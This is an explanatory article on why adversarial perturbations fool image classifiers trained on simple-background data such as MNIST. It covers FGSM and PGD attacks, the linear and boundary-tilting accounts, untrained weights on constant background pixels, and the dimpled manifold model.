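# What adversarial perturbations exploit in image classifiers with simple backgrounds

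## Adversarial perturbations and how gradients find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer without changing the input's true class. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such altered images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One network, built to classify photographs, labelled several altered pictures "ostrich". More than a decade later, *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, still describes resistance to small bounded changes as one of the field's toy problems that remain largely unsolved.

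Adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but harder to explain, and researchers disagree about why they work. Networks may learn patterns that carry real information about the classes but that people overlook, so that the perturbation replaces one class's pattern with another's. Alternatively, training may leave a network's response unconstrained in many directions that didn't matter on the training images, and the perturbation changes the image along those directions. These explanations are hard to tell apart in photographs, because sky, grass and lighting all vary along with the object. Images with a simple background, one that is uniform or nearly so across the dataset, lack most of that variation.

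### Handwritten digits as test material

The standard example is MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe how they made it from black-and-white scans. They shrank each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes, and then placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28×28-pixel image. Background pixels have the value 0, which most displays show as black.

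Researchers now widely consider MNIST too easy, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes, and people can read essentially all of its digits. This makes it useful for studying perturbations, because the true class of an altered 3 is clear and a network that misclassifies it was already accurate on unaltered digits. The digits are also centred, so one can subtract the average 7 from the average 3 to see which pixels separate the two classes, then check whether a perturbation falls on those pixels or on the empty black around them.

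Still, an image with a plain background can contain details that people don't see. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt MNIST from the original scans and found that the old resampling code had left a faint periodic ripple inside thick strokes. A rounding error had also put the average digit half a pixel off centre. Hardly anyone would notice that shift, yet classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set.

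### From pixels to gradients

A classifier receives an MNIST image as a vector x of 784 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network, with parameters θ, turns x into ten scores, one for each digit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest probability gives the predicted class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the prediction fits the true label y. L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and rises to 4.6 when it is 0.01.

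Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and slightly adjusts each parameter to reduce the loss. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* explains that an attack instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), has one entry per pixel. If a pixel's entry is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network computes all 784 entries.

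For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the dot product g·δ. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Every pixel then contributes most when it moves the full distance ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

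The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and steps the opposite way, so as to lower the loss for that class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

FGSM takes one large step and relies on the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

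xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection: whenever a step leaves the allowed region around the original image, Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. With a limit of ε for each pixel, this just means cutting every change off at ±ε. The targeted version again flips the sign and replaces y with t.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's results depend on its starting point by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs reached many separate peaks in the loss surface, far apart and in directions almost at right angles to each other, but the final losses were nearly equal. This supports using PGD to measure robustness. It also calls for caution when interpreting a perturbation, because many others would have worked on the same image.

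### Attack budgets

The number ε is the attack budget, the largest size a perturbation may have under a stated measure. The L∞ measure takes the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 measure takes the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Under an L2 budget the best single step keeps the proportions of the gradient and rescales it to length ε:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

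The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Some attacks don't fix a budget and instead look for the smallest change that succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, minimised the L2 length of the perturbation while requiring the network to output a chosen class and every pixel to stay between 0 and 1.

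The two measures give very different numbers for the same change. If all 784 pixels of a digit move by 0.1, the L∞ size is 0.1 and the L2 length is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Budgets also do not carry over between datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only ε = 0.007 on a photograph but used 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that each pixel there roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

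The choice of measure also affects what a perturbation looks like, which matters a good deal on simple backgrounds. FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. A background pixel to which the network barely responds changes as much as a pixel in the middle of a stroke, so the picture shows the direction of the network's sensitivity but not its strength, which an L2 step preserves. A black pixel already has the value 0, so an attack that keeps pixels in the valid range can only brighten it. On a black background, about half of a random-looking sign pattern would therefore vanish.

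### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an image can have large effects because deep networks are too linear. In a linear function of many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier, people tended to blame the networks' extreme non-linearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" scattered densely through the space of images.

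Suppose a linear score w·x over 784 pixels has weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. The attacker adds 0.1 where the weight is positive and subtracts 0.1 where it is negative. Each pixel then raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the whole image raises it by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784. If the attacker instead chooses the signs at random, the contributions of ±0.001 mostly cancel. The typical shift is then 0.001 × √784, or about 0.028, which is 1/28 as large even though each pixel changes by the same amount. In general, with n pixels and an average weight size of m, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn, while random signs shift it by about εm√n when the weights are of equal size.

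The arithmetic fits what Szegedy and colleagues observed on MNIST. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their account with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within the budget. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% at ε = 0.25. These 2014 figures are for about the simplest model available, but they showed that the weakness does not require depth. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

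Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed this argument using the same 3-versus-7 task. They pointed out that adding pixels increases both the shift εmn and the clean score w·x, so the ratio need not change. They enlarged the digits to 200×200 pixels, more than fifty times as many pixels as before, and trained a new linear classifier. Its error rate was still 2.7%, and it was no easier to fool. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the test digits required an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

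In their other counterexample, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Following its gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, and a person watching would agree that the class had changed. So a linear classifier can have 10,000 inputs without having any adversarial examples.

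Tanay and Griffin found that the 3-versus-7 weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had written that the perturbation was not readily recognisable as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. They probably disagree in part because Goodfellow and colleagues were describing only the signs of the weights, not their sizes, while Tanay and Griffin used the L2 direction.

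Deep networks built from piecewise-linear units divide the space of images into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crosses many such regions, more than a line in a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption that a network is one linear function near an image. It is a weaker objection to FGSM itself, which only requires the slopes to point roughly the same way from one region to the next.

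The part of the argument that still holds explains why a computed change fools the classifier when random noise of the same size does not. It doesn't explain what the weights are aligned with. They might encode a difference between the classes, as they seem to for 3s and 7s, or they might be leftovers that remain because removing them would not have lowered the training loss.

### Features or unstructured directions

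*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known statement of the feature account. It defines a useful feature as a function of the image that correlates with the label across the data. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Suppose, hypothetically, that resampling had given MNIST's 7s slightly greyer edges than its 3s. Edge greyness would then help to predict the label, and a faint change to a few pixels would make it indicate the wrong digit. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it. On this account, an attack adds the non-robust features of one class and removes those of another.

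On the rival account, successful perturbations need not change any useful feature. In Tanay and Griffin's geometric version, training images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and the boundary between two classes extends beyond that part. The boundary may tilt so close to the data that a short step off the data crosses it. The step follows an off-data direction, along which the training images vary little or not at all, so training error gives no information about how the network should respond there. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use "adversarial bug" to mean a successful perturbation that changes no useful feature and exploits a quirk of one trained network.

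Few researchers now think that one account explains all adversarial perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that vulnerability might have other sources. Crawford and colleagues found both kinds of perturbation on small colour photographs and photographed house numbers, with bugs more common at small budgets. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) faults both accounts. Non-robust features alone would not explain why robust networks respond to a set of inputs with far fewer dimensions, and steps off the data cannot be the full explanation because other researchers have found adversarial examples that stay on it. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each mechanism contributes in a given case, which can be tested because the accounts make different predictions.

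Appearance is the weakest test of whether a perturbation manipulates features or exploits unstructured directions, though it is the one people try first. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes non-robust features as generally unrecognisable to people and noise-like when isolated, so a perturbation that looks like noise is consistent with either explanation. Simple backgrounds make appearance somewhat more informative. If the perturbation manipulates features of digits, its strength should lie mostly where digits of different classes differ, on the strokes and in the gaps that another digit would fill. If it exploits unstructured directions, it need not follow the strokes, and much of it may fall on background that is the same for every class.

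A perturbation transfers when it is computed on one network and also fools another. Under the feature account, transfer should be common because networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar features, whereas a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network should fool only that network. Early MNIST results are mixed. Szegedy and colleagues computed minimal perturbations on two networks that differed only in the width of their layers, and found that 6.6% transferred in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Larger random noise fooled neither network. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one member of a group of twelve networks at ε = 0.25, and the group's averaged predictions were wrong on 87.9% of the altered digits. The two studies used different kinds of networks, but the difference in perturbation size probably explains much of the gap. A minimal perturbation stops just past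 one network's boundary, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly, even if both rely on the same feature, which makes low transfer of very small perturbations weaker evidence for quirks than it seems.

A more direct test is to perturb each training image towards some wrong class, label it with that class, and train a new network on the result. If the perturbations contain useful features of the target class, the new network should classify clean, correctly labelled test images better than chance. If they contain only quirks of the old network, the new network's accuracy should stay near chance, which is 10% with ten equally common classes.

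### Changing the training

The accounts also disagree about what should happen when the training changes. Baseline training minimises the average loss on the images as given, with no measure against attacks or false correlations. Adversarial training perturbs the images afresh at each step to raise the network's loss, and then trains the network on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two nested parts:

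minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. A network trained this way has to give up non-robust features, even though they help on clean images. The feature account therefore implies that robustness will rise and clean accuracy will probably fall. If the weakness instead lies in directions that carry no information about the classes, a remedy aimed at those directions should not reduce clean accuracy. One candidate is a penalty on large weights, which discourages strong responses in directions the network does not need to fit the data.

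Causal training addresses a different fault. Its methods are meant to make predictions depend on what determines the label rather than on spurious features, which merely accompany it. For example, MNIST's digits were written by high-school students and US Census Bureau employees. If the students had written all the 7s and the employees all the 3s, untidy handwriting would have been a spurious feature of 7s. A spurious feature need not be non-robust, meaning easy for a small perturbation to reverse. A bright red background that accompanies one class is spurious, but a faint perturbation cannot turn it blue. Conversely, a slight greyness at the edge of a stroke may belong to the digit itself and still be easy to reverse. Under the feature account, causal training should therefore help against attacks only to the extent that the features it removes are also non-robust. If attacks exploit unstructured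 directions instead, it should help only where it happens to constrain those directions.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are a poor guide for an attack, so the network seems more robust than it is. Overconfidence is a common cause. With cross-entropy loss, each pixel's gradient is computed from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If the computer rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1, this difference is zero, so every pixel's gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients of this kind in two networks trained on voting data and attributes them to limited numerical precision. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) avoided the problem on MNIST by rescaling each network's scores after training until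 its median confidence was 0.95.

Masking can also show up in an attack's results. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a third network on which the results did not consistently rise or fall as ε grew. True robustness can only stay the same or fall as ε grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does.

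## Background pixels that do not vary in the training images

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. One such unit computes the sum a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b, where b is a constant called the bias, and passes it on to the rest of the network. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on pixel j:

∂L/∂wⱼ = (∂L/∂a) · xⱼ

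The factor ∂L/∂a is the error signal, which measures how strongly the loss responds to the unit's sum. It is the same for all 784 of the unit's weights. The factor xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j. If that pixel is black in every training image, xⱼ is 0 at every step, so the weight keeps its random initial value however large the error is. Optimisers with momentum or adaptive step sizes do not change this, because they compute each step from the weight's gradients, which are all zero.

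On ordinary digits the leftover weight has no effect, because it multiplies a zero. But an attacker who brightens the pixel by ε changes the unit's sum by εwⱼ. FGSM and PGD use these random weights as well as the trained ones, because the pixel gradient they follow depends on both.

*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 MNIST pixels that are black in all 70,000 images, about 8.3% of the 784. The training set has at least that many, and more if some pixels contain ink only in test images. LeCun and colleagues centred the digits by mass, so lopsided digits extend into the margin. If they had centred each digit's 20×20 box instead, the 784 − 400 = 384 pixels outside it would always be black. Even in the outermost ring of 108 pixels, at least 43 contain ink in some image. FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, has significantly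 fewer pixels that never or rarely change, according to *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023).

### What 65 pixels can do to a score

Suppose a linear classifier starts with normally distributed weights of standard deviation 1/28, a common scale for 784 inputs because √784 = 28. The average size of such a weight is about 0.8 × 1/28 = 0.0285. An attacker who moves each of the 65 constant pixels by ε = 0.3, in whichever direction its weight favours, shifts the score by

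65 × 0.3 × 0.0285 ≈ 0.56

If the altered image has to stay valid, the attacker can only brighten these pixels, which halves the shift to about 0.28. Making the starting weights ten times smaller also makes the shift ten times smaller, 0.056 without this constraint and 0.028 with it.

For a two-class logistic classifier, a score of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence, and subtracting 0.56 lowers the confidence to 92%. Altering the constant pixels alone would therefore change the predicted class only for digits already close to the boundary, although in an attack on the whole image their effect adds to that of the other pixels.

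Perturbing these pixels exploits no feature, because the weights on them carry no information about 3s or 7s. These weights also differ between networks with different random initializations, so this part of a perturbation should not transfer from one network to another. Setting the weights to zero after training, or setting those 65 pixels to black before classifying, removes its effect without changing the prediction on any MNIST digit.

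### Data confined to a subspace

Images can also be flat along a direction that mixes several pixels. If two neighbouring pixels always had the same brightness, for example, no image would vary along the direction that brightens one and darkens the other, even though both pixels vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument about constant pixels to all such directions. They considered a network with d inputs and m hidden units,

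N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

whose sign gives the predicted class. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a unit is active when its input is positive. Their assumptions are fairly strict:

- The training images lie exactly in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ off-data directions.
- The first-layer weights start as independent normal values with variance 1/d.
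- Training adjusts only the first layer, by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m.

They place no restriction on the number of images or on how the classes are arranged within the subspace.

The proof begins by rotating the coordinate axes until the last ℓ coordinates of every image are zero. Because the starting distribution looks the same from every angle, the rotated problem is equivalent to the original one. The last ℓ coordinates now behave just like constant black pixels, so the corresponding part of each weight vector, written ŵᵢ, keeps its starting value. At any image in the subspace, the off-data part of the network's gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k active units. These are k independent random vectors, each with a squared length of about ℓ/(md), so the squared length of their sum is about kℓ/(md). Allowing a factor of two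 for bad luck, Melamed and colleagues obtain

‖off-data gradient‖ ≥ √( kℓ / (2md) )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For MNIST's 65 constant pixels, with half of the units active, the bound is 0.14 and holds with probability 98%. A matching upper bound gives 0.29. If the digits occupied only 32 dimensions, leaving 752 directions flat, the two bounds would be 0.49 and 0.98.

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation will succeed, because units switch on and off as the image moves. For their main theorem, Melamed and colleagues therefore chose a different direction from the gradient. For an image with a positive score, it is

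z = α · ( Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ < 0 − Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ > 0 )

where α sets the length. Moving along z raises the input of every unit that pushes the score down and does not raise the input of any unit that pushes it up. The reason is that each ŵᵢ overlaps with itself much more than with the others. Its squared length is about ℓ/d, while its overlap with the sum of all the rest is only about √(ℓm)/d. Since the formula for z includes every unit, active or not, the direction is the same for all images and only its sign and length vary. It is a universal perturbation, one that works on any image in the subspace. Its length is at most

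8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score.

This second theorem is of limited use for digits, because it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With 784 pixels and two hidden units, ℓ must be at least 258 off-data directions, about four times the number of constant pixels in MNIST. With four hidden units it must be at least 906, more than the number of pixels in the image. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the mechanism very likely works in wider networks too. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If k′ is a quarter of the units, the bound is at least 45 times the score. The theorem mainly shows that the perturbation is short compared with the image when the dimension is high enough. If each pixel has a fixed typical size, the length of an image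 grows as √d, while the scores of the images nearest the boundary grow much more slowly, because training nearly stops once those scores are well above zero.

### Two remedies and their test on digits

If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-data gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Dividing β by ten divides this bound by ten.

The other remedy is L2 regularisation, also called weight decay, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. With a learning rate η, each step multiplies the off-data weights by 1 − ηλ, and the training images do nothing to counteract this. After T steps the weights have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. How much this helps depends heavily on the settings. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) trained a digit classifier with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, for 40 passes over the data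 in batches of 200. Over those 12,000 steps, an off-data weight shrinks by only 1.2%. Shrinking it to a tenth of its initial size would require a λ about 190 times larger. A network trained with weight decay can therefore keep its off-data weights at nearly their initial size.

Melamed and colleagues first tried both remedies on two toy problems, one with 7 points on a line in the plane and the other with 25 points on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. After default training, the boundary between the classes ran close to the line or sheet, so moving a point slightly off that line or sheet changed its predicted class. With smaller starting weights, or with L2 regularisation, the boundary was much further away in that direction.

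Their test on digits used a three-layer network and MNIST images projected onto the 32 directions of greatest variance. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the network, and measured how far PGD had to move 200 randomly chosen images to change their predicted class. Smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool when the attack was limited to directions outside those 32 dimensions or was unrestricted, but had almost no effect when the attack had to stay within them. The network therefore remained vulnerable along directions in which digits differ, and leftover starting weights cannot explain that vulnerability.

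The projection matters for interpreting this result because it created 752 directions with no variation, whereas the original MNIST has no such sharp cut-off. By the paper's calculation, 86 directions hold 90% of its variance and 153 hold 95%. The remaining 5% is spread over several hundred directions in which the images vary a little, and training does change the weights along them.

### Directions that vary a little

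A pixel near the edge of the frame might contain ink in only 20 of the 60,000 training digits. Its weight is updated only by those 20, and if most of them are 7s, ink there looks like good evidence for a 7. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account describes how a linear classifier treats directions like this one, in which the training images barely vary.

They compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weights point along the line from one average to the other. The angle θ between a classifier's weight vector and this line measures the tilt. If the classes are equally common, the average distance from the images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

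½ · ‖average 7 − average 3‖ · cos θ

as the online article *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* derives. At θ = 0 an attacker has to carry a 3 a long way towards the average 7. As θ approaches a right angle, the distance goes to zero.

Tilting the boundary can leave accuracy unchanged. If the images do not vary along some direction, tilting the boundary towards it multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no prediction changes, but the boundary moves closer to every image. If the images vary slightly along that direction, few predictions change. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the original one. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° then reclassifies 0.2% of normally distributed data, while the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its earlier value.

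They showed on the 3-versus-7 task that whether this happens in practice depends on regularisation. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to keep the training images at least a set margin from the boundary, at seven levels of regularisation. At the strongest level, the tilt was 4.8% of a right angle and the weights looked like the difference between the average digits. As they relaxed the regularisation, the weights first took on other smooth patterns, and test error fell to its minimum at the fourth level. At the three weakest levels, the weights looked like random noise, training error approached zero and test error rose again. The tilt reached 92% of a right angle, which by the cosine formula puts the boundary about eight times closer to the images than at the strongest level. An attack on a linear classifier follows its weights, so changing only the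 regularisation changed the perturbations from digit-like to noise-like.

Regularisation affects which images influence the solution, because an SVM's loss is zero for any image beyond the margin. Strong regularisation keeps the weights small and the scores low, so every image is inside the margin and contributes, and the best direction is the one that separates the class averages. Weak regularisation lets the weights grow until most images contribute nothing. The few still on the wrong side then determine the tilt, and the classifier fits them using whatever low-variance directions happen to separate them.

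Tanay and Griffin reproduced this with the artificial images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black or white. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A regularised SVM mostly ignored the corrupted images, with a tilt of 3.2% of a right angle. An SVM without regularisation fitted all of them, and its tilt was 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled this second SVM, even though the half of the image that determined the class was plain.

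### Noise, features and leftovers

The feature account and its rival are hardest to tell apart in directions where the training images vary only slightly. A direction with no variation cannot hold a useful feature, because something that never varies cannot correlate with the label. A direction with slight variation can, and if the correlation also holds on new images, it fits the definition of a non-robust feature well, since a small step can reverse it. Test accuracy helps to distinguish such features from overfitting. Up to the fourth level of regularisation, Tanay and Griffin's SVM became more tilted and more accurate on new digits, so the tilt was picking up real differences between 3s and 7s. Beyond that level, it was fitting chance patterns in the training set.

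The 3-versus-7 experiment also shows that tilting, which the classifier learns from a few images, is a different mechanism from leftover weights, which come from initialisation. Tanay and Griffin divided the directions at right angles to the centroid line into 27 groups of 29, ordered by variance. The training images did not vary along the 145 directions in the last five groups, and the SVM never tilted towards any of them. An SVM's weights are a combination of the training images, so they are zero wherever all of those images are zero. A network trained by gradient descent from a random start would have kept its starting weights in all 145 directions.

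Rescaling the pixels can make tilt much worse. Tanay and Griffin divided each pixel by its standard deviation before training, a routine step called pixelwise normalisation. A pixel that almost never holds ink has a tiny standard deviation, so the division greatly magnifies any change to it. A moderate weight on the rescaled pixel is then equivalent to a huge weight on the original one, but the L2 penalty applies to the rescaled weights and so barely penalises it. The new SVM had a test error of only 1.2%, lower than before, but its tilt was 95% of a right angle. A few pixels near the edge of the frame dominated its weights, and altering pixels outside the digit could change the predicted class. This is probably the clearest demonstration of the background's role on MNIST, although the pixels involved were not constant and varied just enough for training to use them.

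A different rescaling, which gives equal variance to every principal direction of the data, produced a classifier that could be fooled by changes of around 10⁻¹⁸, even though it misclassified only 1.5% of clean digits. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling amplified it. Tanay and colleagues later tilted models on purpose, beginning with MNIST, and found it surprisingly easy to make them more vulnerable.

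There is less evidence for neural networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* compares two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on all ten digits with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.1. The more regularised copy had a lower test error (1.2% against 1.6%), and the perturbations needed to fool it were larger and made more visual sense. Gains in both accuracy and robustness suggest that the weaker penalty had allowed overfitting along some directions. However, the robustness comparison uses only one example of each digit, and the article doesn't report accuracy under attack. It also reports that weight decay seems to help less as networks become more non-linear. Earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights either stopped their network from fitting MNIST or gave no benefit.

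### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Shamir and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation lies along the data. Their dimpled manifold model treats the images as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Early in training, the boundary between classes moves close to all of this surface. Later it develops shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other, so the predicted class changes just off the surface near every image. They observed both phases in two- and three-dimensional toy problems. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could measure only the average distance from the test images to the boundary, which fell over the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated.

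For MNIST, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image, here to 16 numbers, and then reconstructs it. Changing each number slightly gives 16 directions in which the reconstructed digit can vary. They attacked a fully connected classifier with PGD under an L2 budget and split each perturbation into an on-data part, which lies along those 16 directions, and an off-data part, which is the remainder. In one example, the classifier mistook a perturbed 8 for a 2. The on-data part darkened the strokes that close the two loops of the 8, which is roughly how a person would turn it into a 2. The off-data part was larger and hard to interpret. In another example, where the classifier mistook a 9 for a 7, the on-data part darkened the bottom of the ring.

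On average, the on-data part alone produced 8% of the perturbation's effect on the gap between the two classes' scores. When Shamir and colleagues restricted the attack to on-data directions, its perturbations had to be 3.6 times as long as those of an unrestricted attack. When they restricted it to off-data directions, the perturbations had to be only 3% longer than the unrestricted ones. Shamir and colleagues concluded that the networks relied mainly on off-data directions.

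The average perturbation was 3.68 times as long as its on-data part. If the classifier is roughly linear near an image, this ratio predicts all the other results. The on-data part should have 1/3.68², or 7.4%, of the full perturbation's effect. Compared with an unrestricted attack, an on-data attack should need to be 3.68 times as long and an off-data attack about 4% longer. The measurements are close to each prediction, so the results are not fully independent.

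The ratio should also be compared with that of a random vector, because 768 of the 784 directions are off-data by construction. A random vector would be about √(784/16) = 7 times as long as its on-data part. The MNIST perturbations therefore had between three and four times as much of their squared length along the data as chance would produce. Shamir and colleagues note this and suggest that it may be because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. Of their three datasets, only CIFAR-10 gave perturbations that pointed away from the data more than random vectors would (5.59 against 4.89). On ImageNet photographs the ratio was 5.5, against 6.48 for random vectors. So on MNIST, the only one of the three with simple backgrounds, the model's prediction that gradients point away from the data holds mostly because nearly all directions are off-data.

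*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) supports this reading. It studies an attacker who may only move within k randomly chosen directions out of d. Such a subspace contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, so near a fairly flat boundary the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long as usual. With a random quarter of MNIST's dimensions, that is only twice as long. The paper proves lower bounds on the share of images that such attacks fool, and the bounds held for a LeNet trained to tell 0s from 8s. An attack's success within a restricted set of directions is therefore weak evidence about those directions unless one compares it with success in a random set of the same size. In a random 768-dimensional subspace of MNIST's pixel space, the attacker would need a perturbation about 1% longer than usual, slightly less than the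 3% that Shamir and colleagues measured for the off-data directions.

The approximated surface is also rather coarse. The autoencoder's reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 2.1 from the original digits, although the paper's mean squared error implies a much smaller distance. The average unrestricted perturbation had a length of only about 1.0. If 2.1 is right, the surface omits details of handwriting larger than the perturbations, and some of the off-data part of the split may be ordinary variation between digits.

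Shamir and colleagues see their model as compatible with the feature account, and suggest that off-data directions correspond to non-robust features. That can only be true of directions in which images vary slightly, not of MNIST's constant pixels, which make up 65 dimensions of pixel space. Leftover random weights also cannot explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Shamir and colleagues left that question open, hoping that the shared shape of the data would eventually explain it.

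In the setting of the subspace theorem, dimples form even though training cannot change the off-data weights from their initial values. This differs from the account of Shamir and colleagues, who propose that networks develop large gradients away from the data because these make the boundary easier to bend. Suppose the score increases at a fixed rate s as one moves off the data in some direction. The boundary then lies at a height of −N(x)/s above the image x. When training turns a negative score N(x) into a positive one, the boundary passes from above the image to below it. Training changes the score only along the data, and the leftover slope s determines how close the boundary ends up to the image.

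Under both geometric accounts, perturbations against an adversarially trained network should look more like digits. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, so that the gradient lies closer to the data manifold. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which increases the distance to the boundary in directions off the manifold but hardly changes the distance along it.

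### Shared weights, shifted pixels and curved data

The argument about constant pixels assumes a separate weight for each pixel, which convolutional networks do not have. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter, say 5×5 pixels with 25 weights, at every position in the image. The gradient for each weight sums contributions from all positions, including some where the weight multiplies an ink pixel. Training therefore adjusts every weight in the filter, and when an attacker brightens an empty corner, filters trained on strokes respond to it. Untrained weights could still occur in later layers, where a fully connected unit has a separate weight for each filter output at each position. If an output is zero for every training image, its weight never changes. Such positions become rarer with depth, because each later output depends on a larger patch of the image, which will usually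 include part of a digit.

Convolutional networks are still easy to fool. Dohmatob and colleagues computed their LeNet's gradients at 1,000 images and found the direction those gradients had most in common. Perturbing test digits along this single direction fooled the network on a share of them that grew rapidly with the allowed perturbation size. So a universal perturbation is not by itself evidence that a network has untrained pixel weights.

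A more common complication is preprocessing that makes the constant pixels nonzero. Many programs subtract the dataset's mean brightness from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation. The blog post *MNIST with binary color* shows the usual constants for MNIST, 0.1307 and 0.3081. Black then becomes −0.1307/0.3081 = −0.42, so the weights on the constant pixels do receive updates. This removes very little of the problem, because all 65 weights within one unit share an error signal and a pixel value, and so receive the same update at every step. Training changes their average but not the differences between them, so it adjusts only one direction out of 65.

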